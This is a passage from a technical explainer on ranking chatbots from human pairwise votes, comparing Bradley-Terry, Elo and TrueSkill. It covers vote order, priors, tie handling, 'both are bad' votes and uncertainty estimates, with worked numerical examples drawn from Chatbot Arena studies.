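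Averaging doesn't remove the influence of the settings, though. In one of Boubdir and colleagues' simulations, system A was very slightly better than B, and both were much better than C. Averaged over 100 orders of the comparisons, B was 20 points ahead of A when the step size K was 1, but A was 7 points ahead when K was 16.

In the three-vote example, the gap between first and last place was about half the size of the first step. With the translation-contest settings for 1,000 votes, which make the steps smaller, the gap would be only about 0.2% of a step.

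Lee and colleagues' settings made the steps smaller still. With 600 votes per pair, a system's first vote counted about 2% more than its last. Even the most favourable order would have given Blender the equivalent of only about 20 extra wins, and it led the next system by about 380 in wins minus losses. Vote order therefore can't explain the disagreement over Blender's rank.

Before Chatbot Arena moved to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, it averaged its Elo scores over 1,000 shuffled orders. Chiang and colleagues reported that the two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same rankings.

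Ignoring the order of the votes is only right if the systems stay the same. Until the switch to Bradley-Terry, the Arena had combined the votes for two versions of GPT-4 under one name. Counted separately, the March 2023 version scored 1,201 points and the June version 1,152. The operators couldn't tell at first whether the newer version was worse or whether the voters or opponents had changed. They brought the March version back, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes.

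### A system that has never lost

A prior matters most when a system has few votes. Without a prior, Bradley-Terry gives infinite strength to a system that has won every vote, however few.

A leaderboard's order can rest on only a few matches. *Age of LLM* (2026) tests language models by having them play a strategy game against each other. GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches, but that record is compatible with a true win rate as low as 59%. The benchmark ranks models by points per match and uses Bradley-Terry only as a rough check. *Age of LLM* calls for at least 20 matches per pairing, with the models swapping sides, before the ranking is considered stable.

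Suppose a new system, Larch, competes only against Oak, an average system whose skill is already certain. Larch wins its first three votes, then settles at three wins in every four. The table shows Larch's estimated chance of winning the next vote, assuming no ties or drift noise.

| Method | 3 wins from 3 | 30 from 40 | 300 from 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no prior | 100% | 75% | 75% |
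| Bradley-Terry, two imaginary votes | 80% | 74% | 75% |
| TrueSkill, Xbox settings | 87% | 74% | 75% |
| TrueSkill, translation settings for 1,000 votes | 50% | 52% | 61% |

The first three methods give different results after three votes but are within about a percentage point of each other after 40. The last is still far behind after 400. Near the starting point, the Xbox prior has about the same weight as one vote, and the translation version's prior has the same weight as 490. Both versions are TrueSkill, so readers can't tell from the name alone how strongly new systems are pulled towards the middle.

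A strong prior can change the ranking when systems have different numbers of votes. If Larch has won 3 of 3 votes and another system, Maple, has won 300 of 400 against Oak, the first three methods in the table rank Larch first, but the translation version ranks Maple first. It would also rank Maple above a system with 30 wins from 40, although both won 75% of their votes.

Leaving out the prior also involves an assumption. Newman points out that a maximum-likelihood fit in effect treats every strength as equally plausible, however large. This puts nearly all the weight on enormous strengths, which is why a short winning streak can make an estimate infinite.

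Another option is to base the prior on related data. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on four mathematics contests, with 80 attempts at each question. They also had each model answer each question once by always choosing the most likely next word, and used these answers as a prior for rankings based on a single ordinary attempt.

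The prior made those rankings less variable, and on three of the four contests they agreed better with the ranking from all 80 attempts. But it didn't help on the hardest contest. When all four contests were combined, the prior lowered agreement from 0.87 to 0.79 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order.

### Mean skill or cautious score

A single TrueSkill run can give two different rankings, depending on whether the systems are sorted by μ or by μ − 3σ. With the Xbox settings, Larch's three straight wins give it a higher μ than Maple, but also a much higher σ.

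| System | Votes | μ | σ | μ − 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | 3 wins from 3 | 33.6 | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| Maple | 300 wins from 400 | 29.0 | 0.4 | 27.8 |

Larch is almost 5 points ahead of Maple by μ, and TrueSkill gives it an 83% chance of being the better system. But it is 9 points behind by the cautious score, and even ten straight wins wouldn't put it ahead.

Multiples of σ other than 3 can also change the order. Maple moves ahead of Larch when the multiple exceeds the difference between their μ values divided by the difference between their σ values, which is about 1.03 here. Subtracting one σ would leave Larch just ahead, and subtracting two would put Maple first. Sorting Bradley-Terry strengths by the lower end of their confidence intervals can reverse an order in the same way.

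When every system has the same amount of data, a cautious score distorts the ranking less. In Hariri and colleagues' tests, which gave every model the same questions and number of attempts, a method that ranked by a lower bound was the most consistent on three of the four contests, meaning that its rankings from one attempt were the closest to its own rankings from all 80.

The cautious score played no part in the disagreement over Blender, because Lee and colleagues sorted their TrueSkill results by μ.

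### Who faced whom

In the recount of the NCME votes, human 2's share of the points was two percentage points higher than Blender's, but Bradley-Terry rated them almost equally because human 2 was never compared with human 1.

The model predicts an average share of 51.9% for Blender over its nine opponents, including 36% against human 1. Human 2 has the same estimated strength, but its average excludes the 36% and is therefore higher, at 53.9%. The difference in opponents accounts for human 2's whole lead over Blender.

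This adjustment relies heavily on one surprising result, Blender's 55% against human 1. Without that pair, human 2 and Blender would have faced the same seven opponents and each other. Human 2 would then lead by 431.5 points to 412.5, and by about 0.09 in strength.

TrueSkill can also adjust for opponents, but Lee and colleagues' settings almost entirely disabled this adjustment. Under the final ratings, human 1 would have only about a 50.4% chance of beating ConvAI2, excluding ties, although human 1 had beaten it 70–23.

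The effect of the schedule also shows up in larger datasets. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on two sets of votes. One came from a controlled test of 11 systems, each with 501 to 529 votes. The other came from Chatbot Arena and covered 57 systems, each with 954 to 30,416 votes. The comparison included Glicko, a forerunner of TrueSkill, but not TrueSkill itself.

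| Spearman correlation with Bradley-Terry | Controlled test | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Elo | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Glicko | 0.99 | 0.81 |

In the controlled test, the win-rate and Bradley-Terry rankings differed by only two swaps of neighbouring systems, and Glicko differed by one. The rankings differed much more on the Arena votes. The schedule may not be the only reason, because the Arena votes also involved more systems and came from a changing group of voters.

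A different ranking isn't necessarily a better one. When Daynauth and colleagues used each method to predict votes it hadn't seen, Bradley-Terry and Elo both scored 0.87 out of 1 on the controlled test, but on the Arena votes Elo scored 0.90 and Bradley-Terry 0.82. They blamed the gap on the uneven schedule, which they thought made Bradley-Terry overrate strong systems such as GPT-4 Turbo. This explanation isn't fully convincing, because overrating a system that is already the favourite doesn't change the predicted winner.

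Hariri and colleagues found the same close agreement on balanced data across a much larger set of 72 methods. With all 80 attempts, most methods ranked the models almost exactly as average accuracy did, and between 19 and 34 gave an identical order, depending on the contest. The largest disagreements came from a few voting rules and from methods that weighted harder questions differently.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

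When two rankings of the same votes differ, these checks should find the cause. The quickest come first.

1. **Compare the inputs.** Rebuild the win-loss-tie counts behind each ranking, and make sure both fits used the same votes, tie rule and weights. Two Bradley-Terry fits can differ in their weights alone: LMArena's current software, for example, has an option that reweights the votes to treat systems with fewer of them fairly. If two systems met the same opponents equally often, check that a half-win fit with equal weights ranks them by total points. Lee and colleagues' ranking of Blender and Transformer fails this check, so the later ones can't settle that case without the original data.
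2. **Sort TrueSkill's results by μ.** If the rankings now agree, the cautious score was the cause.
3. **Shuffle the votes.** Set the drift noise to zero and run TrueSkill in 100 random orders. If the disputed systems keep swapping places, a single run can't rank them, so use the average or a version that goes through the votes repeatedly.
4. **Weaken the prior.** Rerun TrueSkill with a smaller β, keeping the starting σ the same, and shuffle again because the steps will be larger. On the Bradley-Terry side, add two imaginary votes per system and see whether any ranks move. Systems that move in either test have too few votes for the strength of the prior.
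5. **Check the opponents.** Compare each disputed system's predicted and actual share of the points against every opponent, then refit without one pair at a time. If removing a single pair reverses the order, as it would separate human 2 from Blender, look at the votes on that pair.
6. **Change the curve.** Fit all the votes together with the logistic curve and then with the normal curve, using the same tie rule and equally weak priors. A swap at this stage usually means that the two systems are nearly level or that a single scale doesn't fit the votes.

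## What should a tie count for?

Roughly 20% to 40% of votes in large chatbot datasets are ties, which plain Bradley-Terry cannot represent. Analysts can drop the ties, count each as half a win for both systems, or add a parameter to the model for them. TrueSkill already accounts for ties with its draw margin. The treatment of ties can change the gaps between systems' scores a lot, but it rarely changes their order.

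### Five answers for one pair

Suppose a chatbot called Rowan has 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties against another called Willow. Without the ties, Rowan has won 40 of 70 votes, or 57.1%. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap in strength is ln(40/30) = 0.288, or 50 Elo points. Dropping ties does no harm if they depend only on the prompt, as when somebody asks for a sum that every chatbot gets right, but it discards useful evidence if voters also vote for a tie more often when two chatbots are similar.

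The half-win rule gives Rowan 55 points out of 100, so the gap is now ln(55/45) = 0.201, or 35 Elo points. On average, this has the same effect as making every undecided voter toss a coin. Huang and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena's version, which counts a decided vote as two identical results and a tie as one win and one loss. This is the same rule, because doubling every count leaves the estimated strengths unchanged.

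*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls the half-win rule a heuristic and considers it more natural to give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper proposed a way to do this in 1967. They assumed that a judge can't separate two items unless the difference between them exceeds a threshold, η (eta). With ν (nu) standing for e^η, the probabilities are:

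P(i beats j) = λi / (λi + νλj)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λiλj / [(λi + νλj)(νλi + λj)]

When ν is 1, the threshold η is zero and the model is plain Bradley-Terry. Let d be Rowan's strength minus Willow's. Rowan won 40% of all votes, so d − η = ln(40/60) = −0.405. Willow won 30%, so −d − η = ln(30/70) = −0.847. Solving for both gives d = 0.221, or 38 Elo points, and η = 0.626.

Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the chance of a tie proportional to the square root of the product of the two worths:

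P(i beats j) = λi / (λi + λj + ν√(λiλj))

P(tie) = ν√(λiλj) / (λi + λj + ν√(λiλj))

The parameter ν is zero when there are no ties. For Rowan and Willow it is 30/√(40 × 30), or 0.87. The ratio of wins to losses is λi/λj whatever the value of ν, so the gap between the two chatbots is 50 Elo points, as it was without the ties.

With more than two systems, ties affect the strengths in Davidson's model because all pairs share one tie parameter, ν. On a balanced schedule, the model ranks systems in the same order as the half-win rule, but usually estimates larger gaps between their strengths.

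TrueSkill also uses a threshold, but with the normal curve. If both skills were known, 40% wins and 30% losses would imply a 0.80-point lead for Rowan on the Xbox scale and a draw margin of 2.29. With the Python package's default margin, which is based on a 10% tie rate, the best-fitting lead would be 0.68 points.

The tie rate implied by the margin can be far from the actual rate. Sakaguchi and colleagues' margin of 0.25 implies about 2% ties when β is set for 1,000 votes. If Lee and colleagues kept that margin with their much larger β, their model would have predicted fewer than one tie in 1,000 votes between equal systems. In Blender's NCME pairs, about 30% of the votes were ties.

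The next table puts the five answers on the Elo scale. For TrueSkill, it uses the 55.4% chance of winning that Rowan would have with no draw margin. The last column gives the results if Rowan and Willow tied 300 times instead of 30. The tie settings stay the same in that column because other pairs in the dataset tie about as often as before.

| Rule | Rowan's lead with 30 ties | Rowan's lead with 300 ties |
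|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 50 | 50 |
| Half-win rule | 35 | 9 |
| Rao-Kupper | 38 | 7 |
| Davidson | 50 | 13 |
| TrueSkill's draw margin | 38 | 9 |

Every rule except dropping ties treats the extra ties as evidence that the two systems are close. That conclusion would be wrong if the extra ties came from easy prompts.

### Are ties a sign that two systems are close?

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots. LMArena had 106,000 votes on 55 text chatbots, SearchArena had 24,000 on 13 systems that search for information, and VisionArena had 30,000 on 17 systems that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were ties.

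The researchers compared Elo, TrueSkill, an online version of Bradley-Terry that updates after each vote, and Glicko-2, a later version of Glicko that also tracks how erratic a competitor's results are. Each method processed the votes in date order and predicted each result before using it to update the ratings. TrueSkill could predict ties through its draw margin. For the other three, the researchers added a rule that predicted a tie whenever the two systems' chances of winning were close enough.

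In a second run, the methods still had to predict ties but didn't update the ratings after them. The researchers had used the first 5% of each dataset to tune the margin for predicting a tie, with tie updates switched on. They kept the same margin for the second run, so the tuning didn't favour ignoring ties.

| Method | SearchArena, with tie updates | SearchArena, without | VisionArena, with tie updates | VisionArena, without | Average relative gain, all three datasets |
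|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.9% | 45.0% | 42.8% | 45.1% | 3.0% |
| Glicko-2 | 47.0% | 47.9% | 46.9% | 47.0% | 0.7% |
| Online Bradley-Terry | 46.3% | 47.3% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 1.1% |
| TrueSkill | 46.9% | 46.9% | 47.2% | 47.5% | 0.5% |

Ignoring ties improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and dataset. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come simply from making fewer updates. The gains in the last column are relative, so a 1.1% gain on an accuracy of 47% is only about half a percentage point.

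Tang and colleagues also varied the margin for predicting a tie. At every level of accuracy on wins and losses, the ratings that ignored tie updates predicted ties better.

TrueSkill, Glicko-2 and online Bradley-Terry were typically within half a percentage point of one another in accuracy, and Elo trailed them by a median of 3.6 points. Tang and colleagues suggest that ignoring ties helped Elo most because it doesn't model uncertainty, but their online Bradley-Terry doesn't model it either. Its update after a win or loss has the same form as Elo's, so the difference between the two probably comes from step size and the treatment of ties.

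To find out where ties come from, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts from 3,000 LMArena votes for difficulty and subjectivity, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Ties were 37% more likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 35% more likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. Most of the other ratings made no clear difference, although voters called fewer ties on the most subjective prompts. This makes sense, because any chatbot can answer a very easy question, and two correct answers to a factual question may be almost identical.

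Closeness in rating was a much weaker predictor of ties. Across all 106,000 LMArena votes, the tie rate hardly changed with the gap between the two systems' ratings, except among the 10% of votes with the widest gaps, where ties were only 4% to 11% less likely.

This is weaker evidence against the tie models than it seems, because they also predict little change in the share of ties unless the gap is large. The next table shows the share each model predicts with the settings from the Rowan and Willow example.

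| Gap in Elo points | Rao-Kupper | Davidson | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 28% | 29% | 28% |
| 200 | 23% | 27% | 24% |
| 400 | 11% | 20% | 13% |

Rao-Kupper would predict a fall of about 4% to 11% at a gap of 100 points, and Davidson would predict about the same at a gap of 100 to 200. If few LMArena pairs were further apart than that, both models would produce a nearly flat tie rate. Ties can therefore become rarer as the gap grows and still provide very little evidence about which of two similar systems is better.

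### The limits of a sequential test

The accuracy comparison is of little use for judging a standard Bradley-Terry leaderboard, which usually fits all the votes together. The ratings in Tang and colleagues' online version never converge, a drawback it shares with Elo, as Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil note in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (2024).

The online version also gave ties extra weight. For a tie, it applied a win update and a loss update at the same time. If E is the first system's expected chance of winning and η is now the step size, the combined change in its rating is:

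η(1 − E) + η(0 − E) = 2η(½ − E)

That is twice the change the half-win rule would make. Some of the benefit of ignoring ties may have come from removing this extra weight.

Ties also do less damage in a full fit. In a sequential method, each tie pulls the current ratings together, and later votes have to push them apart again. In a full fit, the half-win rule shrinks most gaps by a similar proportion, which leaves the predicted winner the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* fitted Bradley-Terry to about 1.8 million Arena votes, once counting every undecided vote as half a win for each side and once using only the decided votes. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.999, so the overall order must have been almost the same, though neighbouring systems could still have changed places.

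### How many tie parameters?

The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models both assume that two pairs with the same strength gap tie equally often. This assumption can fail badly, as it does in Lee and colleagues' votes on the ESL prompts. Blender won heavily against both DialoGPT and one version of ConvAI2, but only 11% of the votes were ties against DialoGPT, compared with 35% against ConvAI2.

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, let the tie threshold differ between pairs. Their data came from Chatbot Arena and covered about 1.37 million votes on 129 systems, of which 20.4% were ties. A separate threshold for each of the 3,455 pairs would have risked fitting noise, so they built each threshold from numbers belonging to the two systems:

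ηij = gi · φj + gj · φi

Here gi is a short list of numbers estimated for system i in the fit, and φi is a list of the same length that the researchers fixed in advance. Each dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Ameli and colleagues tried lists of 1, 10 and 20 numbers. They preferred to add the two systems' contributions rather than multiply them, because a low value for one system could then wipe out the other's effect.

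The table shows the typical error in the predicted number of ties for a pair, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. The "fitted" columns come from models fitted to all the data. For the "new data" columns, the researchers fitted the models to 90% of the data and tested them on the rest.

| Tie parameters | Rao-Kupper, fitted | Rao-Kupper, new data | Davidson, fitted | Davidson, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
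| One for all pairs | 103.5 | 67.4 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| 1 per system | 99.2 | 74.3 | 90.1 | 42.7 |
| 10 per system | 23.1 | 32.1 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| 20 per system | 16.8 | 66.4 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

Using ten parameters per system cut the error on new data by more than half. Using twenty gave the best fit to the training data, but did no better on new data than a single shared parameter. With twenty, the model had 2,709 parameters for 3,455 pairs, and Ameli and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting.

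They describe the improvement on ties as two orders of magnitude. That fits their results for each system's overall share of ties, but the fitted error for individual pairs fell only about sixfold.

Gains were smaller on two other measures in the same study. One is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed ones. The study weights every pair equally in this measure, however many votes the pair had. On new data, using ten numbers per system left the divergence unchanged at 0.032 for Rao-Kupper and lowered it from 0.033 to 0.030 for Davidson. The benefit was therefore mostly in pairs with many votes.

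The other measure is the likelihood per vote. With one shared parameter, the Rao-Kupper model gave the actual result of a vote a typical probability of 36.4%. With 20 numbers per system, this rose only to 36.6%, even on the data used for fitting. Including plain Bradley-Terry in this comparison would be unfair, because it divides the probability between two outcomes instead of three.

Ameli and colleagues got nearly the same ranking from 30 statistical models, including Bradley-Terry with half-wins, Bradley-Terry without ties, and the two original tie models. Any two models agreed on the order of at least 98% of pairs of systems (the lowest Kendall's tau was 0.96), and most of the disagreement was among the lower-ranked systems. Allowing correlations between systems' performances affected the order more than the treatment of ties did.

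A tie model helps predict how often voters will call a tie, but it adds little to a leaderboard that only ranks chatbots. LMArena released its ranking software with plain Bradley-Terry and an extension for features such as answer style. HUMAINE, another leaderboard based on human votes, does use a tie parameter.

### Votes that reject both answers

Chatbot Arena added a "both are bad" button in April 2023. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analysed votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ordinary ties. A rule for counting "both are bad" votes therefore affects almost as many votes as a rule for counting ordinary ties.

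An ordinary tie compares two answers with each other, but a "both are bad" vote also compares them with a standard in the voter's mind. The study models this by giving each voter a threshold. If even the better answer falls below it, the voter rejects both. One answer may still be better than the other, but the vote doesn't record which.

Researchers have handled "both are bad" votes in at least three ways. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) drops them and counts ordinary ties as half-wins. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), people play two computer games built by AI agents and choose the better one. It counts both ties and "both are bad" votes as half a win for each side. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database of Arena votes, gives half a point for a tie but zero for "both are bad", the same as for a loss.

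Suppose 14 of the 30 ties between Rowan and Willow were "both are bad" votes. If all 30 ties count as half-wins, Rowan has 55 points and Willow has 45, a gap of 35 Elo points. Dropping the 14 "both are bad" votes changes the score to 48 to 38 and widens the gap to 41 Elo points.

If ties count as zero for both systems, the score is still 48 to 38, but out of 100 votes instead of 86. Rowan's average falls to 48%, even though voters preferred it more often than its opponent. Each tie is now a loss for both systems, which Bradley-Terry can't use because one system's loss has to be the other's win. An average score can include these double losses, but it then depends on how difficult the prompts and how demanding the voters were.

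Voters became more demanding. Among pairs of chatbots in the study whose versions never changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ordinary ties stayed flat. In the 14 pairs with many votes both early and late in the period, the "both are bad" share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The trend remained when the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and it also appeared among votes from the same internet address.

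Voters rejected both answers more often and picked a winner less often. When they did pick a winner, the stronger system's share of those votes showed no trend in 2024.

Counting rejections as half-wins makes this change in voters look like a change in the systems. Suppose the stronger system in a pair always wins two thirds of the decided votes, and 19% of all votes are ordinary ties. If rejections rise from 10% to 24%, roughly the increase seen during 2024, the calculated gap falls from 84 Elo points to 67, although neither system has changed. If the analyst drops rejections but keeps ties as half-wins, the gap falls only from 94 to 89. If the analyst uses only decided votes, it stays at about 120.

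The two systems rank in the same order in all of these calculations, which helps explain why the study's two sets of ratings agreed so closely. The drift matters more when somebody compares gaps from different months or uses the share of rejections to judge whether a chatbot has become worse. The study proposes separating the two kinds of judgement by having voters always choose the better answer and also say whether each one is acceptable.

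## Why do the two report different uncertainty?

When Lee and colleagues fitted both models to the same chatbot votes, Bradley-Terry gave smaller errors. They thought this was probably because Bradley-Terry is parametric and TrueSkill is not, but both models are parametric. The difference more likely came from TrueSkill's settings and from comparing numbers in different units.

### Both models are parametric

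Both models are parametric because they estimate one number per system and use a fixed formula to turn those numbers into probabilities. Fang and colleagues put the logistic and normal models in one family, whose members differ only in the formula that turns the gap between two systems' numbers into probabilities. They also mention a model that is only partly parametric because it doesn't fix this formula in advance.

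The explanation is right that sharing a few numbers across many pairs reduces error. Suppose ten evenly matched systems receive 600 votes per pair, with no ties. Estimating one pair's log-odds from its own 600 votes gives a standard error of 0.082. Bradley-Terry also uses indirect evidence from the other 44 pairs, which cuts the error to 0.037. But TrueSkill uses indirect evidence too, so this can't explain why its errors were larger.

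### What each number measures

A Bradley-Terry standard error describes variation between repeats of the test, and software usually calculates it from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. If the peak is sharp, small changes in the strengths make the votes much less likely, so the error is small. For a single pair with n votes, where p is the first system's chance of winning, the standard error of the gap in strength is:

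1 / √(n × p(1 − p))

With a hundred votes between two evenly matched chatbots, the estimated gap in their ratings has a standard error of 0.2 in log-odds, or 35 Elo points. If the votes split 90–10, the same precision takes almost three times as many votes.

TrueSkill's σ is the standard deviation of the model's probability distribution for a system's skill. It depends on the votes, but also on its starting value, the performance noise (β) and the drift noise (τ). A σ of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing β, which sets the scale of the skill scores. When two systems are close, one point of skill is worth about 47 Elo points with the Xbox β of 4.17, but about 1.2 with a β of 165.

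Neither Bradley-Terry's standard error nor TrueSkill's σ grows much when the model fits badly. Bradley-Terry's predicted share for Blender against human 1 was 19 percentage points too low, but a standard error based on the curvature is calculated as if the fitted probabilities were correct. TrueSkill's σ shrinks after every vote, even one that contradicts the current ratings, unless drift noise offsets the decrease.

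### Why a reference system has no error

Votes determine only the differences between systems' strengths, so a system's standard error depends on the zero point its strength is measured from. The table shows the standard errors for three choices of zero point, leaving out ties. It uses the earlier chain of four systems, in which Alder met only Birch, Birch also met Cedar, and Cedar also met Dogwood.

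| | Dogwood fixed at zero | Birch fixed at zero | Average fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Birch | 0.40 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Cedar | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Dogwood | 0 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Gap between Alder and Birch | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Dogwood, the reference system, has zero error in the first column because its strength was chosen, not estimated. Any uncertainty about Dogwood appears in the other systems' errors instead. Likewise, Chatbot Arena fixed Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 points, so that score had no error by definition.

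The standard error of the gap between two systems doesn't depend on the zero point, so it is the right number for deciding whether one is better than the other. It can't be calculated from the two systems' separate errors alone. With Dogwood fixed, Alder's 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 3.4 and Birch's from 1.0 to 2.6. The intervals overlap, but the gap between Alder and Birch is 0.69, about three times its standard error of 0.22. That standard error is small because both estimates depend on the same votes between Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, so their errors rise and fall together.

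TrueSkill has a similar problem, because the votes give no information about the average level of skill. With ten systems and the Xbox starting values, an exact calculation without drift would never bring any σ below 2.6, however many votes were collected. It could still estimate the gaps between systems very precisely, because all ten share the uncertainty about the average, which cancels out when one skill is subtracted from another. TrueSkill's usual updates discard the correlations between systems, so σ keeps falling, as if the opponents' skills were almost known.

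On a balanced schedule, this approximation gives reasonable errors for gaps. It works less well on a chain, where the uncertainty should build up from one link to the next. For the gap between Alder and Dogwood, Bradley-Terry gives a standard error of 0.46, while TrueSkill without drift would give roughly 0.35 on the same scale.

### How drift noise stops σ from falling

With the usual game settings, σ levels off at about 0.8, however many votes arrive. Each vote removes some uncertainty, and the drift noise adds a fixed amount back. The two balance when:

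τ² = s² × w / (2β² + 2s)

Here s is a system's variance just before the vote, including the drift, and the opponent is assumed to have the same variance. For an even pair without ties, w is 0.637. The TrueSkill Python package defaults to β = 25/6 and τ = 25/300. These values give an s of 0.626 and a σ of 0.79 both before and after the vote. Without drift, TrueSkill would reach that σ after about 100 votes.

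Drift noise also makes older votes count less. At this balance, a vote loses half its influence on a system's mean skill after about 62 further votes on that system. A chatbot with 5,400 votes would therefore have a rating based mostly on its last few hundred. If the systems never changed, this would waste evidence and make σ too large, since their ratings would vary by only about 0.55 from one repetition of the test to the next.

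Without drift noise, TrueSkill's σ keeps shrinking as votes accumulate. Each vote on an evenly matched pair adds about 0.637 / (2β²), or 0.0183, to 1/σ². With ten evenly matched systems, 600 votes per pair and no ties, each system appears in 5,400 votes, which brings 1/σ² to about 99 and σ to 0.10. The next table compares this σ with the other errors under the same assumptions.

| Method | Error as printed | One system, in Elo points | Gap between two systems, in Elo points |
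|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, average fixed | 0.024 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Bradley-Terry, one system fixed | 0.037 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| TrueSkill, game settings | 0.79 | 37 | 52 |
| TrueSkill, game settings without drift | 0.10 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| TrueSkill, translation-contest settings | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Without drift, TrueSkill's game settings give nearly the same error as Bradley-Terry for the gap between two systems. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) uses a shortcut for the error of one system. It adds up p(1 − p) over all of the system's votes and takes the inverse as the variance, which treats the opponents' strengths as known. The game settings without drift give exactly the same error as this shortcut. So the two models can give nearly the same uncertainty if TrueSkill has a weak prior and no drift noise.

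### What probably happened in 2020

Drift noise is unlikely to explain the errors in the 2020 study. Lee and colleagues don't list their settings, but they followed the translation-contest version of TrueSkill, in which Sakaguchi and colleagues set the drift noise, τ, to zero.

The more likely cause is the very large β, which would be 165 for the NCME prompts. Each vote would then add only about 0.000012 to 1/σ², which starts at 4. After 5,400 votes, σ would have fallen only from 0.5 to 0.496, so an error bar based on σ would depend almost entirely on the starting value.

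β grows with the total number of votes, so σ shrinks less when there are more votes. With ten systems, 1,000 votes would reduce σ to about 0.42, but 26,400 votes would reduce it only to 0.496. This did little harm in the translation contest, because its clusters came from the spread of ranks over many runs.

Lee and colleagues seem to have plotted σ. Their caption says the chart shows "a confidence of the guessed score", and the Python package's documentation similarly describes σ as "a confidence of the guessed rating". With the translation settings, the mean skills would have run from about −0.9 to 1.4, each with a σ of about 0.5. The recounted Bradley-Terry strengths run from −0.35 to 0.64, with standard errors of about 0.025. Even with both sets of scores rescaled to the same spread, TrueSkill's error bars would have looked almost nine times as wide.

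Converted to Elo points, however, TrueSkill's σ would be only 0.6, compared with Bradley-Terry's error of about 4. This would be far too small, because the prior assumes that all the systems are almost equal, but the best and worst systems were about 170 Elo points apart in the recount.

If the study used the package's default settings instead, drift noise would explain the larger errors, and σ would be about 0.8. Either way, a reported σ of 0.5 or 0.8 isn't directly comparable to a standard error on the log-odds scale.

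### Votes that share a prompt or a rater

Both models treat every vote as independent evidence. Three people who judge the same two answers are not fully independent, because all three will probably notice if one answer is nonsense. If each prompt has m votes and any two of them have a correlation of r, the variance grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × r

Lee and colleagues usually collected three votes per prompt and reported agreement of 0.1 to 0.5 by Fleiss' kappa. If we substitute kappa for r, the variance is 1.2 to 2 times as large as the models assume, so the 600 votes for a pair carry only as much information as 300 to 500 independent votes. Collecting one vote on each of 600 prompts would have given more information.

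The same answers also appear in many pairs. Blender gave one answer to each of the 200 NCME prompts, and about 27 votes across its nine pairs depended on each answer. A correlation of 0.1 among those 27 votes would multiply the variance by 3.6 and nearly double the standard error. Blender's votes showed almost no agreement within its pairs, so the effect may have been smaller for Blender than for other systems.

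The uncertainty estimate should allow for shared prompts, by treating the 200 prompts as a random sample, if the aim is to learn which chatbot would win on similar new prompts, but it doesn't need to if the aim is only to learn which one voters prefer on these exact prompts.

Raters can cause the same problem. In the 2020 study, about a thousand people cast nearly 90,000 votes, about 90 each. If some people always prefer long answers, their votes repeat that one preference many times. Huang and colleagues make a similar point about Chatbot Arena, where the same people, or similar ones, may judge several prompts.

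Careless raters also create a bias that more votes cannot remove. Suppose attentive voters would choose A over B 70% of the time, but a fifth of all votes are random guesses. A's share falls to 66%, and the estimated gap shrinks from 147 Elo points to 115. With 10,000 votes, the standard error is less than 4 points, so the 95% interval would miss the true gap by a wide margin.

### Robust errors and bootstraps

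A robust standard error uses the actual misses instead of assuming that the votes are independent and the model is right. For each vote, take the actual score minus the predicted share, where a win scores 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0. Add these differences within each group of related votes, such as all the votes from one rater, and call the total R. For one pair, the robust standard error is:

√(ΣR²) / (n × p(1 − p))

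Suppose ten raters each cast ten votes on the same pair. Six always choose A and four always choose B, so A wins by 60 to 40. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.20, or about 5 percentage points in A's share. When the votes are grouped by rater, R is +4 for six people and −6 for four. The squares add up to 240, so the robust error is √240 / 24, or 0.65. This is about 15 percentage points, which is the right error for ten independent opinions.

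With more than two systems, the same calculation uses matrices. Statisticians call it a sandwich estimator because the term for the misses sits between two copies of a term for the curvature. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the robust error still describes how much the best-fitting strengths would vary across samples, but it doesn't correct the model's prediction for any particular pair.

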